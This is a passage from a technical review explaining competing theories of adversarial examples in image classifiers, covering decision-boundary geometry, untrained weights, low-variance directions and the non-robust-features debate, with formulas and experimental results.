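Goodfellow and colleagues tested a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine (MP-DBM), a generative model that also classifies MNIST digits well, with an error of 0.88%. Most generative models were unsuitable because either their predictions were not differentiable, which would have left an attacker without a gradient, or they needed an ordinary classifier on top, which might itself have been the weak point. The MP-DBM had neither problem. On adversarial examples with ε = 0.25, its error rose to 97.5%, higher than that of the ordinary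 maxout network. Being generative is therefore not enough to make a model resistant, though Goodfellow's team left open whether some other form of generative training would help.

The other hypothesis is that each network has its own quirks, which would cancel out in an average over many networks. The test used an ensemble of twelve maxout networks trained on MNIST, each with a different random seed for the initial weights, the dropout masks and the order of the training images. Perturbations designed against the whole ensemble, with ε = 0.25, gave an error rate of 91.1%, so averaging gave no protection against an attacker who targeted the ensemble.

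The linear explanation predicts this. An average of linear functions is a linear function whose weights are the average of the individual weights. Averaging removes the random differences between the networks and keeps what they have in common, which on this account is what the attacker exploits.

Goodfellow and colleagues also computed perturbations on only one of the twelve networks, and the ensemble still had an error rate of 87.9%. That is about three percentage points lower than when they used all twelve. If the errors came mainly from each network's own quirks, the other eleven should have outvoted the one attacked. However, all twelve networks had the same design and training images, so the experiment rules out only quirks that come from the random seed.

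## The boundary explanation: decision boundaries that run close to the data

The linear explanation attributes adversarial examples to the large number of pixels in an image. Tanay and Griffin found that argument unconvincing and proposed in 2016 that adversarial examples depend on where the decision boundary lies relative to the data. Natural images occupy only a small part of image space. A boundary can separate the classes well in that part and still pass very close to every image, in directions in which the images hardly vary.

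We can picture the data as a sheet of paper, with black dots on its left half and white dots on its right, and image space as the room around it. A pane of glass standing upright along the middle line separates the two colours, and the shortest route from a dot to the glass runs across the paper towards the other colour. Tilting the pane about that line until it lies almost flat doesn't change how it classifies the dots, because it still cuts the paper along the same line. But the pane now passes just above the dots on one side and just below those on the other, so a tiny step off the paper crosses it.

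### Mirror images and the nearest-centroid classifier

Tanay and Griffin worked this out for linear classifiers with two classes. Let c be the weight vector, rescaled to length 1, and c₀ the offset. The score d(x) = x·c + c₀ is then the distance from the image x to the boundary, and its sign gives the side. The mirror image of x is

m(x) = x − 2d(x)c

which is the nearest image with exactly the opposite score. On their definition, a classifier has no adversarial examples if mirroring all the images of each class produces the other class. This avoids having to choose a perturbation budget.

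They built a toy problem that meets the condition. Every image is 100 pixels square with random noise in its left half, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. Mirroring an image from the black class through the classifier's boundary turns its right half white, so the result belongs to the other class.

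Real classes are rarely mirror images of each other, so Tanay and Griffin also needed a graded measure. Their reference point is the nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the training images of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearer average. Its boundary lies halfway between the two averages, at right angles to the line joining them, so the averages are mirror images of each other across it. This is the only linear classifier that can be free of adversarial examples on a given problem, though it may have them too.

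For class averages i and j, they define the strength of a classifier's adversarial examples as

strength = arctan( ‖j − m(i)‖ / ‖i − m(i)‖ )

Suppose the boundary passes through the midpoint between the averages, which lie a distance D apart. Let δ be the angle between the classifier's weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier. Then m(i) lies D cos δ from i and D sin δ from j. The ratio of the second distance to the first is tan δ, and the strength is the angle δ. At δ = 0, mirroring the average 3 gives the average 7. As δ approaches a right angle, the mirror image of the average 3 becomes almost indistinguishable from it.

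### Tilting along a direction of low variance

A large angle need not harm accuracy. Let a be an image's position along a direction that separates the classes, and b its position along a direction in which the data barely vary. Tilting the boundary by an angle θ gives the score

a cos θ + b sin θ

If b is zero for every image, the score is a cos θ, which has the same sign as a for any tilt θ less than 90 degrees. Tilting the boundary then changes no labels, but it multiplies each image's distance to the boundary by cos θ. The boundary can therefore come as close to the data as we like without reducing accuracy.

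If b varies slightly, some labels change. Tanay and Griffin calculate the share for data that follow a normal distribution centred on the boundary, with variances v_a and v_b in the two directions. Tilting from θ₁ to θ₂ changes the label of a proportion

(1/π) · [ arctan(√(v_b/v_a) · tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v_b/v_a) · tan θ₁) ]

of the images. In their example, v_b/v_a is 10⁻⁶ and the boundary tilts from 10% to 90% of a right angle, or from 9° to 81°. Only 0.2% of the labels change. The factor cos θ falls from 0.99 to 0.16 over the same range, so a typical image ends up about six times closer to the boundary. Tilting further, to 99% of a right angle, would bring it about 63 times closer and change 2% of the labels. As long as the data vary at all in the chosen direction, extreme closeness has some price, but the price can be very low.

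The calculation shows that a tilted boundary can classify well, but not why training would produce one. Tanay and Griffin looked for an explanation in overfitting.

### Three types of adversarial example

Their classification compares each classifier's angle δ with its error rate. Type 0 adversarial examples are those of the nearest-centroid classifier. Type 1 examples affect classifiers that deviate from it only as far as needed to reach the lowest possible error, so their vulnerability comes with some gain in accuracy. Type 2 examples affect classifiers that deviate further. This extra tilt is unnecessary, because another classifier exists that is at least as accurate and harder to fool.

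Regularisation largely determined which type appeared in their experiments. They used support vector machines, here linear classifiers trained to leave the widest possible gap between the classes. A setting called C controls how heavily training penalises images that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side, and a low C means strong regularisation.

In one test they replaced 5% of the toy images with pure noise, so no classifier could have an expected error below 2.5%. With suitable regularisation, δ was 3.2% of a right angle. Without it, the classifier fitted every training image, including the noise, and δ rose to 97% of a right angle. Although this classifier was linear, its adversarial perturbations were faint, fine-grained and meaningless to the eye, much like those that fool deep networks on photographs.

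The 3s and 7s of MNIST gave a similar result. As C rose from 10⁻⁵ to 10, δ grew from 4.8% to 92% of a right angle. If the boundary passes midway between the averages, then at 92% the mirror image of the average 3 is only about an eighth as far from the original as it would be at δ = 0. Test error was lowest at C = 10⁻². As C increased further, the training error approached zero while the test error rose, and the weights shifted into directions of low variance. They never shifted into directions with no variance, because a classifier cannot use those to fit anything.

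Tanay and Griffin therefore suggested that the adversarial examples of deep networks are also of type 2, a result of overfitting through some curved equivalent of tilting. Their evidence for this is mainly how the perturbations look, and one of their own results weakens the overfitting explanation. When they rescaled each pixel before training and chose C for the best accuracy, test error fell slightly to 1.2%, yet δ was 95% of a right angle. With another common rescaling, which gives every direction in the data the same variance, a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to cross the boundary, and test error was still only 1.5%. Rescaling magnifies the low-variance directions, so penalising large weights afterwards no longer keeps the boundary away from the images in pixel space. A deep network's hidden layers also transform the image, and Tanay and Griffin conceded that nobody knew how to regularise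 such networks effectively.

### The dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) extended the idea to curved boundaries and proposed that these form in two phases of training. In a short clinging phase, the boundary moves very close to the image manifold. In a longer dimpling phase, it bends slightly around the training images so that each ends up on the correct side.

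Their illustration uses a flat sheet of red and blue clusters, arranged like a chessboard at mid-height in a cube. The trained network separated the colours with a nearly horizontal surface that followed the sheet, with shallow dimples passing below the red clusters and above the blue ones, rather than with the vertical walls one might expect.

Suppose the boundary starts well above the sheet and the network classifies points below the boundary as blue. The blue clusters are already classified correctly, so they exert almost no pull, while each red cluster pulls the boundary down. Where the boundary starts below the sheet, the blue clusters pull it up. Shamir and colleagues compare this to shaping a thin piece of metal with small hammer blows, nearly all of which push it towards the data. Once the boundary is close, the network can classify neighbouring clusters confidently with only shallow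 bends in the boundary, because its score changes steeply at right angles to the sheet. The same steepness puts an adversarial example within a very short distance of the data.

The model also accounts for how the perturbations look. In the paper's example, the direction from a cat picture towards real pictures of guacamole runs roughly along the manifold, but the shortest route to the region labelled "guacamole" runs at right angles to the manifold, so the perturbation looks nothing like guacamole. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples generated against its current weights, would on this account make the dimples deeper. The attacker then has to go further off the manifold, and the smallest perturbation that works starts to include some movement along it, towards the real target class.

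Shamir and colleagues could observe the two phases directly only in low dimensions. They trained a two-layer network with 4,000 hidden units on points along a line in a plane, and again on points in a plane within a cube. In both cases the boundary came very close to the data within a few epochs (passes through the training set) and then gradually dimpled to fit the labels.

For photographs, they measured the average distance from test images to the boundary while ResNet50, a 50-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10. The distance dropped rapidly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further. This agrees with the model but is a fairly weak test, because an average distance doesn't show the boundary's shape. The boundary was also close to the images before training began, which is expected from earlier theory. Daniely and Shacham (2020) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer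 from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* that in most networks with random weights and layers of decreasing width, most inputs have an adversarial perturbation whose length is at most on the order of the input's own length divided by √d, where d is the number of input values. In high dimensions, much of the closeness may therefore come from the starting weights, and less of it from the clinging phase than in the cube.

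### Weights that training never changes

If the starting weights already make a network vulnerable, training might be expected to repair them. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that in one setting it cannot. They consider a network

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x)

with m hidden units and two classes, given by the sign of N. Only the first-layer weights wᵢ change during training. They start as random Gaussian values with variance 1/d, while each uᵢ is fixed at +1/√m or −1/√m. The training images all lie in a flat subspace P, which leaves ℓ of the d dimensions unused.

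When unit i is active, the gradient of N with respect to wᵢ is uᵢx; otherwise it is zero. Each training step therefore adds a linear combination of training images to wᵢ. All training images lie in P, so every update does too. The part of wᵢ outside P, written ŵᵢ, keeps its random initial value throughout training.

For example, if a corner pixel is blank in every training image, the gradient for each weight attached to it is always multiplied by zero, so those weights keep their random initial values. They don't affect the model's output on training or test images, where the pixel is blank, but they do when an attacker brightens it.

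At any image in P, the gradient of N in the unused directions is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over the active units. Melamed and colleagues show that its length is at least

√( (k/m) · (ℓ/2d) )

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), where k is the number of active units. If half the units are active and half the dimensions unused, this is about 0.35, whatever the size of the image. Changing a score of 5 to zero would then take a step of length 14 or less, if the gradient stayed constant along the way. An image with 150,528 values of around 1 has a length of 388.

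Since gradients can change, they also proved that an actual adversarial perturbation exists. It points along

Σ ŵᵢ (units with uᵢ < 0) − Σ ŵᵢ (units with uᵢ > 0)

or in the opposite direction, depending on the image's class. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so a step this way raises the input of each unit with a negative output weight, almost independently of the others, and lowers the input of each unit with a positive one. The score falls until its sign changes. One direction serves for every image in P, and only its sign and the length of the step depend on the image.

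The guarantee describes growth with dimension and is loose at realistic sizes. The proof requires the number of unused dimensions, ℓ, to be at least 32(m − 1)·ln(m²d), where m is the number of hidden units and d is the number of input values. For an image with 150,528 input values and a network with 100 hidden units, the minimum is about 67,000, which is possible. With 1,000 hidden units, it is about 823,000, more dimensions than the image has. Melamed and colleagues call this requirement a limitation of their proof technique.

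They also derived two remedies. The first is to start with smaller random weights, which shrinks the unused part in proportion. The second is L2 regularisation, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. Training on the data counteracts this shrinkage inside P but not outside it, so the unused part decays towards zero. To test the first remedy, they trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Smaller initial weights in the first layer moved the boundary further away in the unused directions and left the distance within the 32 dimensions almost unchanged. A five-layer network trained on points along a line showed the same pattern with either remedy.

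Real images do not lie exactly in a flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 153 directions capture 95% of the variance in MNIST and 216 capture 95% in CIFAR-10, but the other 5% is spread over the remaining directions, so the weights there do receive some training. A curved manifold can also bend through far more directions than it has dimensions, and they leave that case as an open problem. Many networks also train with their proposed remedy, L2 regularisation, for long enough to wipe out untrained weights, yet remain easy to fool.

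### Directions that training learns slowly

In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) study directions of low variance instead of unused directions, which is closer to real data. They give the example of a classifier that tells birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most cases, but a hummingbird's wings are shorter than those of some insects. The presence of a beak varies little but separates these cases, so a good classifier needs both features.

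Gradient descent learns the high-variance direction much faster than the low-variance one. It uses a single step size for every direction, and that step must be small because the loss curves most sharply along the high-variance direction. For logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, Haldar and colleagues show that the number of steps needed in the low-variance direction grows with the ratio of the variances. At the ratio in Tanay and Griffin's example, learning would take about a million times as long. Meanwhile, the network reaches a low loss with a boundary that makes poor use of the beak and runs too close to the data.

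This conflicts with Tanay and Griffin's view that a classifier becomes vulnerable by relying too much on low-variance directions. Haldar and colleagues hold that it relies on them too little. Which explanation fits depends largely on whether these directions contain information about the class. In the noisy toy problem they contained none, and fitting them did harm. In the example of birds and insects they are essential, and a classifier that learned them fully would leave a wide gap between its decision boundary and the data.

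The two accounts also differ on what longer training should do, and Haldar and colleagues tested this with networks trained only on unaltered images. On MNIST and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), the loss was near zero after about ten epochs, but accuracy under PGD attack kept rising for up to 1,000 epochs. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD attack reached about 60% after 4,000 epochs, at a max-norm budget of 8/255. They cite 0% as usual for ordinary training and 47% for adversarial training.

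A result this good may partly reflect a failure of the attack. When a network becomes extremely confident, the computed probability of the correct class can round to exactly 1. The gradient is then exactly zero, and PGD fails even if an adversarial example lies nearby. Haldar and colleagues used no other kind of attack. The gains also disappeared in networks with batch normalisation, a very common component that rescales the inputs to each layer. In theory, too, complete training does not guarantee robustness. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, by Vardi, Yehudai and Ohad Shamir, describes settings in which fully trained two-layer networks remain vulnerable to small perturbations, even though robust networks that fit the same data exist.

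### Recent tests

Few experiments on large networks have measured how the boundary lies relative to low-variance directions, but several from 2026 bear on parts of the explanation. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) supports the idea that a small set of directions accounts for most of an attack's success. For each input, it computes a small subspace from the network's structure and removes the part of the perturbation that lies in that subspace. Attacks then succeeded 9.20% of the time instead of 28.01%, while taking out a random subspace of equal size lowered the rate only to 25.42%. Because the subspace comes from the network, the test does not show whether the data vary little within it.

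If unused directions cause adversarial vulnerability, larger images should be easier to attack, because raising the resolution adds pixels much faster than content. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports this trend on image sets made to isolate the effect of resolution. On one set, the mean squared change per pixel in an untargeted attack fell about fifteenfold, from 0.000667 at a resolution of 64 to 0.0000432 at 400. The paper leaves open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the data or the networks.

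Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, found a looser parallel in three models that answer questions about images. As an attack proceeded, the models' internal representations tended to shift towards the directions that the next layer's weights shrink the most, and steering them there made the attack stronger. These directions need not be the ones in which the data vary little.

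*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that the decision boundary's closeness to the data in directions off the manifold cannot be the whole explanation, because adversarial examples also exist on the manifold.

### How far the boundary explanation accounts for transfer

This family of explanations is weakest at explaining transfer. Shamir and colleagues call transfer the main open problem for their model. They hope the shape of the image manifold, which all networks trained on similar data share, will help solve it.

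A shared manifold does not by itself explain why perturbations transfer. In the cube, the only way off the sheet is up or down, so two networks must have similar adversarial directions. Even there, one network may put "red" above the sheet and the other below it, so that a step that fools the first makes the second more confident. Image space has far more directions off the manifold. For ImageNet, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with 3,584 dimensions, which leaves 146,944 dimensions at right angles to it. Two decision boundaries can therefore both run close to the manifold and still be closest to a given image in unrelated directions.

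In the theorem on untrained weights, Melamed and colleagues build their universal perturbation from one network's random starting values. A second network with different starting values gives a different direction, and with 100,000 unused dimensions the cosine similarity between the two would typically be about 0.003, so perturbations of this kind should hardly transfer. Yet perturbations made for one of Goodfellow and colleagues' twelve networks, which differed only in their random seeds, fooled the whole ensemble on most images. Untrained weights may add to a network's vulnerability, but they cannot explain that result.

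Overfitting explains transfer slightly better. If decision boundaries tilt to fit accidents of the training set, networks that share a training set could have boundaries that tilt in similar ways. This matches the MNIST experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, in which perturbations transferred best between networks with the same training images. But overfitting does not explain why many perturbations still transferred between networks with no training images in common.

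If decision boundaries in separately trained networks run close to the data in the same directions, something in the data has to determine those directions. The low-variance features that Haldar and colleagues describe could do so if they carry information about the class, because a feature that helps one network classify images, such as a beak, also helps another.

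## The feature explanation: predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks share adversarial directions because those directions contain real information about the classes. On their account, photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label on both training and new images, but a small perturbation can reverse these patterns. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor ears and tails over other patterns that predict equally well. The classifier therefore learns the faint patterns too, and an attacker can reverse them. Perturbations transfer because networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar patterns.

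Tanay and Griffin blamed adversarial examples on networks overfitting to chance patterns in the training set, which better regularisation might prevent. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, preventing overfitting will not be enough, because the patterns that the perturbations exploit also hold for images the network has never seen.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Take two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. How furry an image looks could be a feature. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the label:

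E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over images x and their labels y. It is γ-robustly useful if a correlation of at least γ remains after an attacker has changed each image in the most damaging way allowed:

E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. It predicts the label on natural images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong label on average.

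For linear features the calculation is short. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, considers f(x) = a·x / s. If a has length 1, s is the standard deviation of the data along a. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε can lower y · f(x) by ε/s, so the correlation that remains under attack is

E[ y · f(x) ] − ε/s

Suppose the correlation is 0.3 and ε is 0.5. If s is 5, the correlation falls to 0.2 and the feature is robust. If s is 1, the correlation falls to −0.2 and the feature is non-robust, although it predicts the label just as well on natural images. It therefore makes sense to look for non-robust features in directions of low variance, which the boundary explanation also relies on.

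Goh looked for useful but non-robust features in CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs, using the images' principal components (the directions in which they vary most, next most and so on). The fine-grained components were less robust but also less useful, and no single component was clearly both useful and non-robust. Goh could make such a feature by adding up many non-robust components that each predicted the label weakly.

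### Images rebuilt from a robust network's features

If non-robust features make networks vulnerable, removing them from the training images should make an ordinarily trained network harder to fool. Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to filter out the non-robust ones.

They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, which spread evenly would change each value by about two of the 255 brightness steps. Let g(x) be the activations in the layer just before the output. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and altered it over 1,000 gradient steps to minimise

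‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂

where x_r is the altered image. They then gave x_r the label of x. The random starting point matters because its own class has no connection with the new label. Any feature of the starting image that the robust network ignores should therefore be useless for predicting labels in the new training set.

As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. They then trained new networks on each set, without adversarial training, and tested them on unmodified CIFAR-10 test images.

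| Training method and images | No attack | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |

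Changing only the images raised accuracy at the smaller perturbation budget from 4.49% to 48.20%. The training data therefore affect how vulnerable a network becomes, even under ordinary training. The effect also appeared when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to rebuild the images, so the images did not simply encode the first network's weights.

Most of the robustness of adversarial training was still missing at the larger budget, and later tests found a wider gap. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. They measured about 19% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, close to the original figure, but only 12.37% at a max-norm budget of 4/255. At 8/255, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reported 2.0% for a network trained on rebuilt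 images and 61.6% for an adversarially trained one.

Crawford and colleagues attribute the gap to non-robust features that remain in the rebuilt images. Li and colleagues conclude instead that some of the vulnerability comes from the model, so changing the data alone would not remove that part. In any case, the filter is imperfect because the optimisation can change features that the robust network does not use.

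### Training on images that all look mislabelled

The better-known experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For every training image, they chose a new class t and used PGD to perturb the image until the network classified it as t, keeping the L2 norm of the perturbation at or below 0.5. They labeled each perturbed image with its class t and trained a new network on these images.

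To a person, the whole training set looks mislabeled. A picture of a frog, for example, is labeled "horse", and its only connection to horses is a perturbation too faint to see. But the new network trained on these images classified many unmodified test images correctly.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the new classes at random in one version of the experiment and by a fixed rule in another. The rule moved every image to the next class in the list, so all frogs became "horse" and all horses became "ship". They also ran the experiment with an L2 budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dogs, birds and fish.

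| Training labels | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet.

The fixed rule gives lower accuracies but stronger evidence. With random labels, the visible content of an image doesn't predict its label, so the new network can learn little except the perturbations. Under the fixed rule, the visible content predicts the label perfectly. A network could fit the training set by learning to label frog shapes "horse", and it would then get almost every ordinary test image wrong. On CIFAR-10, however, 43.7% of the network's answers were correct and only 16.2% followed the shifted labels, so it had relied more on the faint patterns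 than on the visible ones.

When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on a robust network instead, the preference reversed, and 65.5% of the answers followed the shifted labels while 5.8% were correct. A small perturbation hardly changes a robust network's output, so another network can learn little about the new class from it.

*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) describes two possibilities that the experiment is meant to distinguish. A network might be over-sensitive to directions that have no value for classification, or it might rely on directions that help it classify new images. In the first case, a perturbation towards "horse" would move the image in a direction unrelated to real horses, and a second network trained on such perturbations would learn to use that direction and fail on ordinary photographs. The second network succeeded on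 ordinary photographs, which is evidence that at least some of the perturbation's content is useful.

Overfitting and other faults can produce adversarial examples, but "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" claims that fixing those faults would leave networks vulnerable as long as they use non-robust features. The paper does not claim that all adversarial examples come from such features, or that the dataset is the only cause.

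### Two Gaussian classes

Ilyas and colleagues made the argument exact by analysing two classes that follow normal distributions with opposite means, μ and −μ, and the same covariance Σ. The most accurate classifier outputs the sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ. If the directions vary independently, this classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance.

In an example with two directions, the class means are ±3 with variance 9 along the first, and ±0.1 with variance 0.01 along the second. In each direction, the means lie one standard deviation from zero, so both predict the class equally well. But the first has a weight of 0.33 and the second a weight of 10. An average member of class +1 has a score of 2, and bringing that score to zero takes a shift of 6 along the first direction but only 0.2 along the second.

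The classifier measures change relative to the spread of the data, while the attacker's budget measures it in pixel values. Ilyas and colleagues prove that this mismatch determines the vulnerability. For an attacker who pays a price C for the size of the perturbation, the extra loss is, up to a constant factor,

Σᵢ [ Cvᵢ / (Cvᵢ − 1) ]² − d

where vᵢ is the variance in direction i and d the number of directions. With C = 200, the second direction contributes 3 to this sum and the first contributes 0.001. For a given total variance, the extra loss is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction.

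They also show that adversarial training, for small enough budgets, learns the true means but replaces each variance v by

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

where λ falls as the budget grows. Setting λ to 1 for illustration, the variances become 10.9 and 1.1, and the weights 0.275 and 0.09. The classifier now nearly ignores the second direction. An average image lies 2.9 from the boundary instead of 0.2, but accuracy falls from 92% to 84% because the classifier has given up half of its evidence.

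This kind of trade-off is common but not inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a two-dimensional problem in which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, and adversarial training finds it although ordinary training does not.

The classifier in this model is linear, so the feature explanation is compatible with the linear explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues explain how numerous small changes add up through a network's weights, and Ilyas and colleagues explain why the weights are large in directions that people do not notice.

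### Leaked robust features

The relabelling experiment assumes that a small perturbation leaves robust features unchanged. But when labels are random, a network can learn from even a slight change in a robust feature. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can change it by 0.1. The feature is clearly robust, and random relabelling alone would leave it uncorrelated with the new labels on average. But the attacker raises it by 0.1 in every image labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in every image labelled "dog", which creates a weak correlation. A network could learn this correlation and use it to classify real cats.

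In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh measured how much accuracy could come from leaked robust features. Goh trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled images, using only the ten features of a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10, and tested it on the ordinary test set. The new classifier's accuracy was 23.5% with random labels and 6.81% with the fixed rule.

Goh compares the 23.5% with a total accuracy of 88%, but the 88% is for Restricted ImageNet. The figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, so leakage could account for a larger share than Goh's comparison suggests. Goh also calls the estimate a weak lower bound, because non-linear robust features might leak more.

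The fixed rule avoids the problem. A dog relabelled "cat" still has a feature value of about −0.9, which points away from the new label, so a network that used this feature would do worse on ordinary test images. Goh's result of 6.81%, below the 10% expected from guessing, is consistent with this. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy under the fixed rule. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed rule partly for this reason.

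Goh also objects that the definition of useful, non-robust features includes mixtures of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one, because an attacker can reverse the mixture through its useless part. Engstrom and colleagues accept this but argue that the fixed rule excludes such mixtures as an explanation of their results. The perturbation would reverse only the useless part, and the new network would learn to connect the useful part with the wrong class. Both sides regard a better definition as an open problem.

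### Learning from a model's errors

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations are needed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, reaching 63.1% test accuracy, and ran it on the 50,000 training images. Wallace kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong, labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unmodified, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

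In another version of the experiment, Wallace took a network that recognised MNIST digits with 99.1% accuracy and used it to label pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels then classified 91.04% of real digits correctly.

Wallace attributes the result to distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another from its outputs. The first model's errors contain information about how it classifies, and the second model recovers some of it. On this view, the relabelling experiment is a special case of distillation and gives no particular insight into perturbations.

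Engstrom and colleagues accept most of this description but disagree about what it implies. If a half-trained network calls a horse on grass a "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, a second network can learn that association from the error and use it to recognize real frogs. The second network has then learned a useful feature from the first, as they had hypothesized. They also point out that mislabelled examples whose labels match a model's predictions are not always enough, since Preetum Nakkiran had constructed perturbations that fooled a network but from which a new network learned nothing useful.

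The two experiments also differ in how information from the first network reaches the second. Wallace's labels came from the first network, so they could carry information about how it classifies images without any change to the images themselves. In the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, chance or a fixed rule chose the labels, and the first network influenced only the perturbations. Whatever the second network learned about real horses from the data labeled by the fixed rule must therefore have come through the perturbations. Wallace's results still show that a network can learn from a training set that makes no sense to people, even without adversarial perturbations.

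### How a perturbation can contain the training data

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out a case in which learning from perturbations provably succeeds. They consider a network with one hidden layer and two classes, trained for an unlimited time on images that are almost at right angles to one another. An earlier theorem shows that this network has the same decision boundary as a linear classifier with the weights

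u = Σₖ λₖyₖxₖ

where xₖ and yₖ are the training images and labels, and every λₖ is positive. The best perturbation of length ε towards a new label t, also +1 or −1, is ε · t · u/‖u‖. A single perturbation is therefore a faint blend of all the training images, with one class added and the other subtracted.

Now suppose a second network trains on the perturbed images with random new labels tₙ. If these images are also nearly at right angles, the same theorem gives its weights, with new positive factors λ′ₙ:

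Σₙ λ′ₙtₙ(xₙ + ε · tₙ · u/‖u‖) = Σₙ λ′ₙtₙxₙ + ε(Σₙ λ′ₙ) · u/‖u‖

Each tₙ appears twice in the last term, and tₙ² is always 1, so every perturbed image adds to the same vector u. In the first term, the images have random signs and mostly cancel. With enough training images, the second network classifies most test images as the first one did. The exceptions are test images that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest.

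These conditions are far from those in practice. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions, and at most 3,072 of them could be at right angles to one another. The theory also requires smaller perturbations than researchers normally use. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), by the same team, removes the condition on the data. The perturbation is again a weighted sum of training images plus a bounded remainder, but the hidden layer must be very wide, and its required width grows at least as fast as the square of the number of input values. In the team's experiments on artificial Gaussian data, about 100 units were enough.

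Kumano and colleagues also tested real image collections. On CIFAR-10 they obtained 77.1% accuracy with random labels and 42.8% with the fixed rule. They then added perturbations to random noise instead of photographs, so that nothing visible in the original pictures could help the networks. Networks trained on the perturbed noise classified 27.9% of MNIST digits and 30.2% of FashionMNIST pictures correctly. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10.2%, no better than guessing, so the theory's prediction for noise did not extend to colour photographs.

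### Are the features useful for anything else?

Li and colleagues argued that a real feature should help with more than the task it came from. They rebuilt images from a robust and an ordinary network, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and trained new networks on them using ordinary classification and three methods that need no labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to recognise two altered copies of the same image. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with natural images.

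With robust features, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 on CIFAR-10 and 0.672 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. With non-robust features, the lowest ratios were 0.307 and 0.134. Non-robust features did much better in ordinary classification, with a ratio of 0.645 on Tiny ImageNet. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained with labels but poorly between training methods.

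This limits how general the features are but doesn't refute the claim that they predict labels. Training without labels does little to make a network learn a faint pattern alongside a much stronger visible image, so a low ratio may partly reflect how faint the pattern is.

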